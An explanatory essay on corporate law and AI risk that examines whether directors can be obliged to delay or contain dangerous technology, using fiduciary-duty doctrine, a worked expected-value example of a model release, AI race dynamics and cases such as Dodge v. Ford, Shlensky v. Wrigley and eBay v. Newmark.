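# Can company directors be given a legal duty to contain risky technology?

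## Boards, fiduciary duties and the idea of containment

A company's board of directors has the final say over what the company does. US law places fiduciary duties on directors, meaning legal duties to act for someone else's benefit, and lawyers usually interpret these duties as favoring profit. That interpretation becomes awkward when a company makes something that could do serious harm. Suppose an AI company's safety staff tell the board that a new model may be dangerous and that they need three more months to find out. The finance staff reply that the delay will cost billions of dollars. Whichever way the directors vote, they are spending other people's money, and if the safety staff are right, they may also be risking the lives of people who have never heard of the company. The directors therefore need to know whose interests the law requires them to serve.

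In the orthodox view, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Founders and their lawyers have tried to change this through the legal structure of several AI companies, and some reformers would impose a change by statute. Judging these efforts requires some understanding of what holding a technology back would involve and what duties directors already owe.

### What containment means

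Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies." In the book's account, this ability must exist at any stage of development or deployment. A company can therefore have containment while it sells its product, as long as it could still stop.

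With AI, containment can depend on how a company releases a model. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it has published them, a point that the podcast host Rob Wiblin put to Suleyman in a 2023 interview. A board that votes to publish the weights is giving up containment permanently, which makes a three-month delay seem a smaller sacrifice by comparison.

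In the book's starkest example, Suleyman recalls a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic where a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers was falling. These machines, which print strands of DNA to order, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor argued that someone could soon use one to make a pathogen more transmissible and more lethal than anything in nature. Suleyman and Bhaskar favor screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous sequences, among other remedies. A company that sells DNA by mail would then face a small version of the AI board's problem, since screening costs money and turns some customers away.

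Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, generally thinks of containment as a set of guardrails, and reserves sealing a technology off completely for extreme cases like rogue malware and pathogens. He also lists features that make a technology easier or harder to contain. A general-purpose technology is harder to contain than one with a single use, and a cheap one is harder than an expensive one. A ready substitute makes containment easier. Governments could ban chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer alternatives existed. By most of these criteria, AI is hard to contain.

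In past successes at containing technology, governments set the limits and companies worked within them. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Nuclear weapons stayed in few hands because the nuclear powers pursued a policy of nonproliferation, and because the weapons are expensive and hard to build. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman credits strict licensing for the safety of modern aircraft. These precedents offer little guidance for a board that contains its own product against its own commercial interest and without a regulator requiring it to.

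Suleyman and Bhaskar nonetheless give companies a role in containment. Their plan has ten steps, which they picture as concentric circles running from computer code out to treaties and popular movements, and they hold that no step is enough alone. In the step on business, they start from the premise that profit drives the technology and that any route to safety must account for this. They call for "new accountable and inclusive commercial models that incentivize safety and profit alike." Hurt (2023), a software executive who welcomed the book, quotes Suleyman's statement that reconciling profit and social purpose "in hybrid organizational structures" is the best way to navigate what lies ahead. The proposal concerns incentives and forms of organization. Suleyman and Bhaskar admit that making such hybrids work in practice is "incredibly hard," and they concede that the ordinary stockholder-owned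 company has the advantage of simple lines of accountability and results that anyone can measure.

Suleyman knew the difficulty first-hand, since DeepMind had tried and failed to obtain a new legal form within Google. In 2023 he told Axios that he and his fellow AI founders had "all set up public benefit corporations," for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the people the company affects and a stated public benefit. This was not true of OpenAI, which, as Axios pointed out, was then a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. A legal duty on directors would be another way to build containment into a company, and it would have to fit around the duties directors already have.

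### What directors owe, and to whom

Stockholders elect the directors, usually once a year. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. Delaware's company statute gives the board, not the stockholders, the authority to manage the company, so stockholders cannot simply order the release of a new model.

Shareholders can, however, replace the directors. Votes are allocated by share, so an investor or founder who holds most of the votes can often choose the whole board. Some companies give their founders' shares ten votes each, which lets a founder keep control after selling most of the company. Delaware law also lets holders of enough votes act by written consent, without waiting for a meeting, unless the company's charter (its founding legal document) forbids it. Shareholders could therefore remove a board within a week of its vote for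 the three-month delay.

Directors owe a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. In the leading example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive and without studying the merger agreement. The price was well above the market price of the shares, but the court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves about the company's value. Applied to the dangerous model, the duty of care would mean reading the safety staff's findings, questioning the people who wrote them and perhaps paying for outside tests, but it would not determine how the directors should vote.

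The duty of care also exposes directors to much less financial risk than it once did. A year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature allowed companies to put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of care, and such clauses are now standard.

No charter clause of that kind can excuse disloyalty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and without self-interest. A director breaches it if she votes to delay the model because she secretly owns part of a rival. So does a chief executive who sits on the board and hides the safety findings from the other directors to protect a bonus. Good faith also rules out knowingly steering the company into breaking the law, even when that would be profitable. Outside regulation can therefore constrain the board's decisions, because a loyal director cannot vote for a release she knows a statute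 forbids.

Directors owe both duties to the company and its stockholders. They do not owe fiduciary duties to customers, employees or the public, who have other protections such as contracts, product liability law and safety regulation. On the usual reading, the board considers harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also harms the company, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation. The company may bear nearly all the harm from a defective toaster in this way, but it would bear only a small fraction of the harm from an engineered pathogen, because the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

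Under the business judgment rule, courts decline to second-guess a decision that informed, disinterested directors made in good faith. *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware case, framed the rule as a presumption. The judge assumes that the directors informed themselves and honestly believed they were serving the company, and a stockholder who challenges the decision must bring facts to show otherwise. Unless the stockholder does so, the decision stands as long as it had some rational business purpose. A stockholder who succeeds removes this protection, and the directors may then have to prove that what they did was fair to the company. The usual justification is that judges are not business people and review failed decisions in hindsight, and that directors liable for every honest mistake would stop taking risks that stockholders want them to take.

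The rule covers a careful decision to wait three months. It equally covers a careful decision to release the model on Monday.

When a board blunders, the company loses the money and each share loses a little value, so the legal claim belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether the company will sue, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. A stockholder can instead bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against the directors on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. The stockholder must have held shares at the time of the wrong, and must either ask the board to bring the case or persuade the court that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Many suits fail on the second requirement.

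A stockholder who thinks the three-month delay wasted billions would have to bring a derivative suit, as would one who thinks a reckless release exposed the company to ruinous liability. A bystander injured by the model could sue the company for the injury but could not bring a derivative suit, because a bystander lacks standing (the legal right to bring that claim).

US courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes about its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. Founders can choose that state, and most large American companies have chosen Delaware for its long record of decided cases and its Court of Chancery, where specialist judges hear company disputes without a jury. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are both based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. A company can later move its incorporation, as Tesla did when its stockholders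 voted in 2024 to move to Texas, so a safety duty that rests on one state's company law binds directors only while their company is incorporated there.

### Permission, obligation and power

Arguments about AI companies often confuse three claims about a board that faces a dangerous product. The first is that the directors have permission to hold the product back, meaning they would not breach a duty by doing so. The second is that they have an obligation to hold it back, meaning they would breach a duty if they did not. The third is that they have the power to hold it back, meaning their decision would stand after investors, staff and business partners had reacted to it.

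Permission is the easiest of these to find. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, argues that directors of an ordinary company can justify spending on safety as part of maximizing its long-term value, and that the business judgment rule would likely protect them. Investors can also promise by contract not to sue, and people in the startup world rarely sue each other anyway. Some AI companies have adopted special legal structures that advertise greater freedom, including the freedom to put the public interest first, but Weiss (2026) concludes that much of this freedom is already largely available in a standard corporation. This is persuasive for the three-month delay, which a board can easily describe as protecting the company's reputation. It is less persuasive for permanently shutting down the company's main product,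 which is harder to justify as serving long-term value.

Allowing directors to hold back a risky technology does not require them to do so. The same discretion protects directors who read the safety report, consider it honestly and release the model. A legal duty would have to specify what directors must do, and someone would have to enforce it. Derivative suits are a poor way to enforce such a duty because they rely on stockholders, and a duty to contain would matter most when obeying it costs stockholders money. Some stockholders might sue over a release that later proved disastrous for the company, but few would sue beforehand to demand a delay that lowers the value of their shares.

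A board can also have an obligation on paper but lack the power to carry it out. Several AI companies have given mission guardians, which can be people or bodies, the power to put the company's mission above its investors' wishes. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) sets out the standard critique of them, which is that they will give way to investors when the company needs to raise more money. According to this critique, a company can pay managers to pursue profit because profit is measurable, but benefit to society is too open-ended for any bonus to track, so guardians gain nothing in particular by standing firm.

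*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, stresses that AI startups depend unusually heavily on scarce talent and on the resources of large technology companies. It concludes that a company trying to protect its mission must attend to everyone it pays in equity, not just its traditional stockholders. An engineer with a large block of shares has as much reason as a venture fund to dislike a costly delay, and can also resign immediately.

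Suleyman told Wiblin that he and his colleagues at Google spent two years setting up an outside ethics board of nine independent members. The members had no legal power to block a technology, and they saw only what the company chose to show them. Suleyman still thought the board was a significant step. It fell apart within a week of its announcement, after a public campaign over one member's past remarks, and three other members resigned.

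OpenAI's directors were far better placed because they had full legal authority over who ran the company. In November 2023 they used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and the company then reconstituted the board that had removed him (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

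## Why profit goals pull against holding technology back

A board working for stockholders will delay a dangerous product when releasing it would cost the company more than waiting. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so this incentive protects the public less as the possible harm grows beyond that amount. Competitors and investors also push the board toward release, and some of that pressure would remain even if the law required directors to put humanity first.

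### A worked example

In the earlier example, an AI company's board can release a model on Monday or give its safety staff three more months. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | What the company earns by releasing now instead of in three months | $2 billion |
| S | What the public gains from having the model sooner, beyond what it pays | $3 billion |
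| p | The chance that an early release causes a disaster | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| H | The harm such a disaster would do | $10 trillion |
| W | What the company is worth, and so the most its owners can lose | $900 billion |

If three months is long enough to find and fix the fault, waiting removes the risk and forfeits only the early gains.

Releasing the model would bring stockholders $2 billion, but it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. Stockholders can lose no more than the $900 billion the company is worth. Their expected loss, meaning the average over many such gambles, is p × min(H, W), where p is the chance of disaster and min(H, W) is the harm or the company's worth, whichever is smaller. That comes to $0.9 billion, so the directors release the model and expect to leave stockholders $1.1 billion better off.

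Society as a whole gains V + S, or $5 billion, from early release. Its expected loss is the full pH, or $10 billion, because somebody bears all the harm whether or not the company pays for it. Waiting therefore makes society $5 billion better off on average.

The company will release at any risk below V/W, or about 0.22%. The public would want an early release only if the risk were below (V + S)/H, or 0.05%. Between those two figures, even well-informed, honest directors will release a model that they would hold back if they counted everyone's losses. The calculation also treats a $10 trillion catastrophe as only 10,000 times worse than a $1 billion accident. If an irreversible disaster is worse than that, the public's threshold should be lower still.

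### Harm to outsiders and limited liability

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The example contains both kinds. The company ignores most of H, which makes it reckless, but it also ignores S, which by itself would make it too cautious. If the company had to pay the whole $10 trillion, it would compare $2 billion with $10 billion and wait, which is what the public would want. But it would also wait at a risk of 0.03%, when the expected harm is only $3 billion and the public would be better off with the model.

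Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders, is an example of counting only one side's losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, finds that it lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that also records who was harmed, including people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. The prospectus leaves them out because its purpose is to protect investors, and the same would be true of any company's prospectus. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else.

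Limited liability explains why W caps the company's loss. Stockholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but accident victims cannot pursue them for more. The company itself can pay only what it owns. In the example, it could cover at most 9% of the harm, leaving the victims to bear the other $9.1 trillion. The actual share would probably be lower, because most of a technology company's market value comes from the future profits investors expect, and a disaster would wipe those out before any court awarded damages.

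Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a full award of damages "judgment-proof." The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof party takes too little care, and engages in dangerous activities too often, because it does not pay for harm beyond the value of its assets. In the worked example, raising the harm H from $10 trillion to $100 trillion raises society's expected loss tenfold but does not change the company's calculation.

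Insurance can sometimes correct this. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge a premium to match the risk, so the company would pay more every year for a reckless release. But Shavell pointed out that a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy such cover, since it would be paying to insure losses that would otherwise fall on others. For the largest AI risks, cover may not be available at any price. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

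As an AI company grows, it has more to lose, but it usually earns more from each release as well, so growth may not remove the incentive to hurry. At a 0.1% risk, the board goes ahead whenever early release is worth more than 0.1% of the company, whatever the company's size. If W were $2 trillion instead of $900 billion and early release still earned $2 billion, the expected loss would equal the gain, and the board would have no financial reason to hurry. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026.

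A disaster would hurt stockholders along with everyone else, but for most of them this barely reduces the expected gain from the release. Someone with $100,000 in the company's shares gains about $122, after allowing for the risk to the shares. If the harm fell evenly on the world's roughly eight billion people, that person's expected share of it would be $1.25.

A fund that owns the same small share of every large company is in a different position, because a disaster would also damage its other holdings. The fund would be better off with the delay if those other companies bore more than about $1.1 trillion of the harm (ignoring what they would gain from the model), but such funds do not sit on the board.

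### A rival that releases anyway

Suppose now that a competitor has a similar model, with an 80% chance of releasing it during the three months whatever the company does, and that a second release would add no further danger. If the company releases now, society's expected loss is $5 billion ($10 billion of expected harm less $5 billion of benefits). If the company waits, there is still an 80% chance that the competitor releases and society faces the same loss, so the expected loss is $4 billion. Waiting is now worth only $1 billion to the public.

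The rival may also be less careful. If its model carries a 0.12% chance of disaster, its release would leave society with an expected loss of $7 billion. With an 80% chance that the rival releases, the expected loss from delaying is $5.6 billion, which is $0.6 billion more than the $5 billion from releasing now. A board that cared only about humanity could therefore honestly vote to release.

When a company has no rival, directors who must count everyone's losses will hold back a technology that they would release if they counted only stockholders' losses. If a rival is likely to release it first, directors may release it even under this broader duty. Restraint then also depends on slowing the rival, for example through a regulation that binds both companies or an agreement between them.

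But the case for going ahead is fragile, because the directors have to guess both how likely a rival is to release and how risky its model is. If the chance of a rival release is 80%, the rival's model has to be only 12.5% riskier than the company's own for release to be the better choice for the public. If the rival's risk is 0.12%, the chance that it releases has to exceed about 71%. Directors who will profit from the release have an incentive to guess high on both. The rival's directors can make the same guesses about them, and if each board thinks the other is slightly more reckless, both will release even though society would have been better off if both had waited.

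The assumption that the rival acts "whatever the company does" is also doubtful. If a company publicly delayed a model and explained why, the rival's customers or a regulator might ask whether the rival's model had the same fault. If that cut the chance of a rival release to 50%, waiting would be worth $1.5 billion to the public, even though the rival was the riskier of the two.

The idea that the winner's precautions set the risk comes from formal models of technology races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can giving them more information about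 one another, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind can do only as much safety work as its lead allows.

The danger in the model also grows with enmity, meaning how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be. A company that cares only about profit has high enmity in this sense, because it earns nothing if it loses the race. A duty to humanity reduces enmity only if the directors believe humanity would do nearly as well if the rival won. Directors convinced that the rival would misuse the technology will race much as a profit-seeking board would.

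In the model, one winner takes the only prize. AI companies have so far overtaken one another every few months, so a company that delays loses some revenue and standing, but rarely the whole race. Companies therefore lose less by holding back than the model implies, unless one company's lead can start helping it pull further ahead.

Anthropic's leaders appear to think that even a short delay could make the company lose to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the registration statement that a US company files before first selling shares to the public. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," which means using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies fill such filings with ways the business might fail, so the claim is partly routine legal caution. But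 it fits with what Anthropic told investors a week later, which was that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A board that believes this would see a three-month delay as far more harmful than the lost sales alone.

Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it considers the other measures for pacing AI development useless unless the whole industry adopts them. The company had already changed its safety policy in this direction. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, recounts that an early version contained a line that could have stopped a release, and that in February 2026 the company replaced that line with goals it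 grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Kaplan presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause does not make the world safer while the others keep moving fast. The worked example supports this argument only if the rival is certain to release an equally risky model. If there is any chance that it won't, waiting gives the public at least some benefit.

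A company can keep a strong model off the market despite competition. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing one. The company was not slowing development more broadly. A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but it can still use the model to develop the next one. In a race to automate AI development, that use may be worth more than the sales.

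### The need for capital and "amoral drift"

Developing leading AI models takes more money than founders or donors can provide, and whoever supplies the money gains influence over the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law, gives the fullest account of how this influence affects a company's mission. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use it for the tendency of publicly traded companies to give up their social commitments over time.

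Hart and Zingales argue that takeover bids can push a company toward profit even when its stockholders are not selfish. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for the shares of a "clean" company, intending to raise its profits by making it "dirty." A stockholder who would reject the bid if the choice were hers alone may still sell, because her few shares will not decide the outcome and she does not feel responsible for it. Enough stockholders reason this way for the bid to succeed. Directors who want to keep control expect such bids and adopt the dirty strategy first. In an AI company, that could mean dropping the three-month delay before a bidder promises to drop it.

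The drift also occurs when no one is bidding for the company, because directors believe the law requires them to maximize share value. Hart and Zingales consider this belief mistaken. A clearly worded duty to consider safety would remove that cause of drift, but it would not stop a stockholder from accepting a high price.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without dispersed public stockholders when the *Harvard Law Review* published the chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The chapter therefore attributes the pressure for profit to staff and suppliers paid in equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders." Startups pay in equity because they have little cash, banks rarely lend to them, and shares are often the only thing they can offer people with scarce skills.

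An engineer who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable employer, since she could lose her job if a gamble fails. If she also owns a large block of shares, the profit she would make from a successful gamble outweighs that caution. Such profits can be very large. An employee share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

Suppliers have even more leverage. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was reportedly in cloud computing credits, and Sam Altman once acknowledged that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively halt OpenAI's work. An ordinary stockholder who disliked a safety delay could sell her shares or sue, but neither would stop the company from operating.

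The main evidence for the theory is that OpenAI reinstated Altman in November 2023 under pressure from staff and Microsoft. The chapter acknowledges that its explanation of why they wanted him back is speculative. Employees may have wanted to protect their shares, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought that the board had treated him unfairly. Any of these motives could explain their threat to resign, so the threat doesn't show which one they had. The argument about leverage is stronger than the argument about motive, because the board had to give way whatever the employees' reasons were.

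*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers weakening the profit motive by giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. However, someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself begun to put profit first could set easy targets. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, so they would do little to discourage risks that cause harm much later. The awards could be delayed, but few researchers would accept a job that made them wait decades for their pay.

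The other idea is to borrow from investors who care about the mission and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers, so that fewer of them need to be paid in shares. Scholars have proposed bonds that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Those loans would penalize existing owners if the mission were abandoned, because the new shares would dilute theirs. Finding enough lenders is difficult. According to the chapter, private companies cannot raise money from the general public, some of whom might accept a lower return for a good cause.

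Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing gave the company the kind of scattered stockholders described in Hart and Zingales's original theory, but special classes of shares leave control with its founders and a trust, so a hostile bidder cannot buy control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses that many of its business partners hold shares without votes. If the superstakeholder theory is right, this offers limited protection, because a partner that supplies computing power can influence the company without a vote.

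Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud services. The company had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. If Anthropic paid them in even installments over 20 years, it would owe roughly $11 billion a quarter, or two-thirds of its current revenue before salaries. Such contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and for that Anthropic needs new models to sell.

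The company nonetheless made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The higher short-notice prices help to explain why AI companies sign commitments so far ahead, even though those commitments make stopping more expensive.

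None of this would prevent a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could easily survive losing the $2 billion in the worked example. The commitments would matter much more if the board wanted to withdraw the company's main product for a year or permanently. The company would then owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had little use for, and its directors would have to choose between containment and the company's survival.

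### When safety is good business

The opposing view is that a careful company makes more money. Customers prefer suppliers they trust, accidents lead to lawsuits, and a company with a good record may face less interference from regulators. Suleyman and Bhaskar hope for business models that reward safety and profit together, and that hope depends on something like this being true.

The worked example leaves more room for this view than its result suggests, because the company's net gain from early release was only $1.1 billion. If a reputation for caution brought in more than that in extra sales, a board that cared only about profit would wait, and the public would be $5 billion better off without any change in the law. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, $1.1 billion is about six days of sales.

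The case is stronger still for ordinary faults. Suppose the safety staff worry that the model might leak customers' files, with a 30% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, all of which the company would bear through lawsuits, refunds and canceled contracts. The expected loss of $6 billion is more than the company's $2 billion gain from early release and more than the $5 billion gain to society as a whole, so the directors and the public would both choose to wait.

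Safety is profitable when the people at risk are also the customers, when they can tell a careful company from a careless one, and when the company could afford to pay for the harm. Airlines come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Passengers are the people most likely to die in a crash, investigators publish the causes, and travelers can book with another airline.

A rare catastrophe meets none of these conditions. Most victims of an engineered pathogen would never have been customers of the company whose model helped to design it, so they could not take their business elsewhere. Buyers could not easily learn which companies were careful. A reckless release with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe will almost always do no visible damage, so customers who judge by results will see no difference between the company that made it and one that waited. Outside testing could reveal the difference,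 but only if testers had access to the models and customers paid attention to the findings. Making companies pay for more of the damage, as some reformers propose, would help with harms that a company can afford to cover, but much less with larger ones.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its stated mission. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but they opened 34% above the offer price. This is only weak evidence that safety is financially rewarding, because investors may have bought the shares for the company's growth and ignored its mission, and nobody knows what the same company would have been worth as an ordinary corporation.

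Some customers dislike restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that the company has since told investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. The company also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

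## How far ordinary company law lets a board hold back

In practice, US courts almost never punish directors for giving up profit if they can connect the sacrifice to the company's long-term interests, although directors often hear that the law obliges them to maximize profit. A strict duty to do so would require the board in the worked example to release its model on Monday, because a three-month delay leaves stockholders $1.1 billion worse off on average. The directors who run a real legal risk are those who announce that stockholders should lose money so that other people can benefit.

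### Cars, baseball and classified ads

*Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, is the case usually cited for a duty to maximize profit. In 1916 Henry Ford owned 58% of the company and controlled its board. The company had just made almost $60 million in a year and held a surplus of nearly $112 million, but Ford stopped paying special dividends. The company could sell every car it made at $440, but he also cut the price to $360, giving up at least $48 million a year. He said his ambition was to employ more men and help them build up their lives and homes. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued for a dividend and an order stopping the company from spending its profits on expansion.

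Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company "has made too much money." They held that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but they may not pursue a different one. The court ordered a large dividend but, as Kawaguchi recounts, it overturned the trial court's ban on the new plant. The judges said they "are not business experts," and they left the price cut alone too.

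Even in this case, Ford kept most of his plan. Rhee (2023) calls the famous passage on profit a gratuitous remark, and according to the magazine Financial History (2022), the decision did not make profit maximization the rule for directors. The judges could have ordered the dividend just because the company had far more cash than its plans required. Much of Ford's trouble came from the reasons he chose to give, and he also had commercial motives that he could have stressed. According to Roe (2021), the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash to build its River Rouge factory.

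Fifty years later, an Illinois court gave a board much more freedom. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games at its ballpark. Nineteen of the twenty major league teams had scheduled night games, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, and the Cubs were losing money on baseball. In 1966 William Shlensky, a lawyer who owned two shares, sued to make the company install lights. Wrigley cited the disturbance to nearby residents, according to the Illinois Courts' history of the dispute. Shlensky alleged that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether night games would help the team financially.

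Shlensky lost, and lost again on appeal in 1968. The appellate judges suggested their own business reasons for Wrigley's restraint, since a run-down neighborhood might keep fans away and reduce the ballpark's value. According to H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, from an online casebook, the holding is that a court will not second-guess a board unless there is fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. But Wrigley's restraint depended on who owned the team. The Tribune Company bought the Cubs in 1981 and began to explore installing lights, and only a state law and a city ordinance kept lights out of the ballpark for a few more years.

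The strictest modern ruling concerned craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a dispute between eBay, which owned 28.4% of craigslist, and Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who owned the rest and dominated its board. After eBay launched a rival site in 2007, the two men took three steps to limit its influence. They adopted a "poison pill," a plan that lets other stockholders buy new shares for almost nothing if an unwelcome buyer's stake passes a set limit. They staggered the directors' terms so that only one seat came up for election each year. They also offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over their existing shares. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%. The court heard evidence that the two men had designed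 the offer to push eBay just below the 25% it needed to elect a director on its own.

Newmark and Buckmaster said the pill protected craigslist's culture of public service. No Delaware court had previously examined whether a company's culture could justify a pill when the board was not trying to promote stockholder value (Voss 2010, *The eBay Decision*). Chandler found that Newmark and Buckmaster had not proved craigslist had the distinctive culture they claimed. He also held that directors who had chosen a for-profit company could not justify a pill by citing a policy of deliberately not seeking value for its stockholders. He canceled the pill and the share issue but upheld the staggered terms (Potter Anderson, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*). The ruling did not require craigslist to start charging for its free ads.

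Ford lost after withholding cash from its minority stockholders, and the craigslist directors lost after diluting eBay's stake. Both used their control against particular stockholders. Wrigley's decision not to install lights affected every share equally, as would a decision to delay an AI model. A delay is therefore easier to defend than a poison pill, even when the directors explain it badly.

### The same delay for two different reasons

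Suppose the company in the worked example is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors postpone the model for three months, at a cost of $2 billion. They record in the minutes that an accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and damage the company's reputation. The business judgment rule protects them, because it requires only a rational business purpose and an honest, informed belief in it. A stockholder might object that the delay cost more than the company's expected loss from a disaster, which was only $0.9 billion, but a judge would not redo the calculation. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, went further and wrote that directors should consider effects on society that bear on the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable.

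Now suppose the directors record in the minutes that the delay will bring the company nothing and that they are ordering it solely for the safety of humanity. A stockholder could argue that they knowingly pursued a goal other than the one their duty requires, which is bad faith and therefore a breach of the duty of loyalty. The usual charter clause that frees directors from damages might not protect them. Meta's directors relied on such a clause in *McRitchie*, and Laster replied that it would not cover directors who deliberately pursued the wrong objective.

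The directors might still win, because a judge could follow *Shlensky* and supply a business reason for them. If they lost, the remedy might be mild. One court made Ford's company pay a dividend and another cancelled craigslist's poison pill, but neither ordered directors to pay damages. A three-month delay would probably end before any trial began.

The rule is more likely to have an effect when the company's lawyers read the draft minutes and ask whether the directors also have a business reason. The directors can legitimately add one only if they believe it, since a pretext is itself a form of bad faith. They can usually believe there is a business reason for a short delay, because $2 billion is only about 0.2% of the company's value.

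### Investors who own the whole market

Directors who delay for humanity's sake might argue that the delay also serves their stockholders, who own shares in other companies that a disaster would damage. In the worked example, a fund with a stake in every large company could be better off with the delay. James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, sued Meta's directors to try to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that campaigns for diversified investors, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

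McRitchie started from the standard formula that directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Sensible investors spread their money across many companies, and institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. Over time, a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the whole economy. McRitchie therefore argued that Meta's directors had to run the company for the benefit of the economy, and that they breached their duty whenever they raised Meta's profits by imposing larger costs on everyone else.

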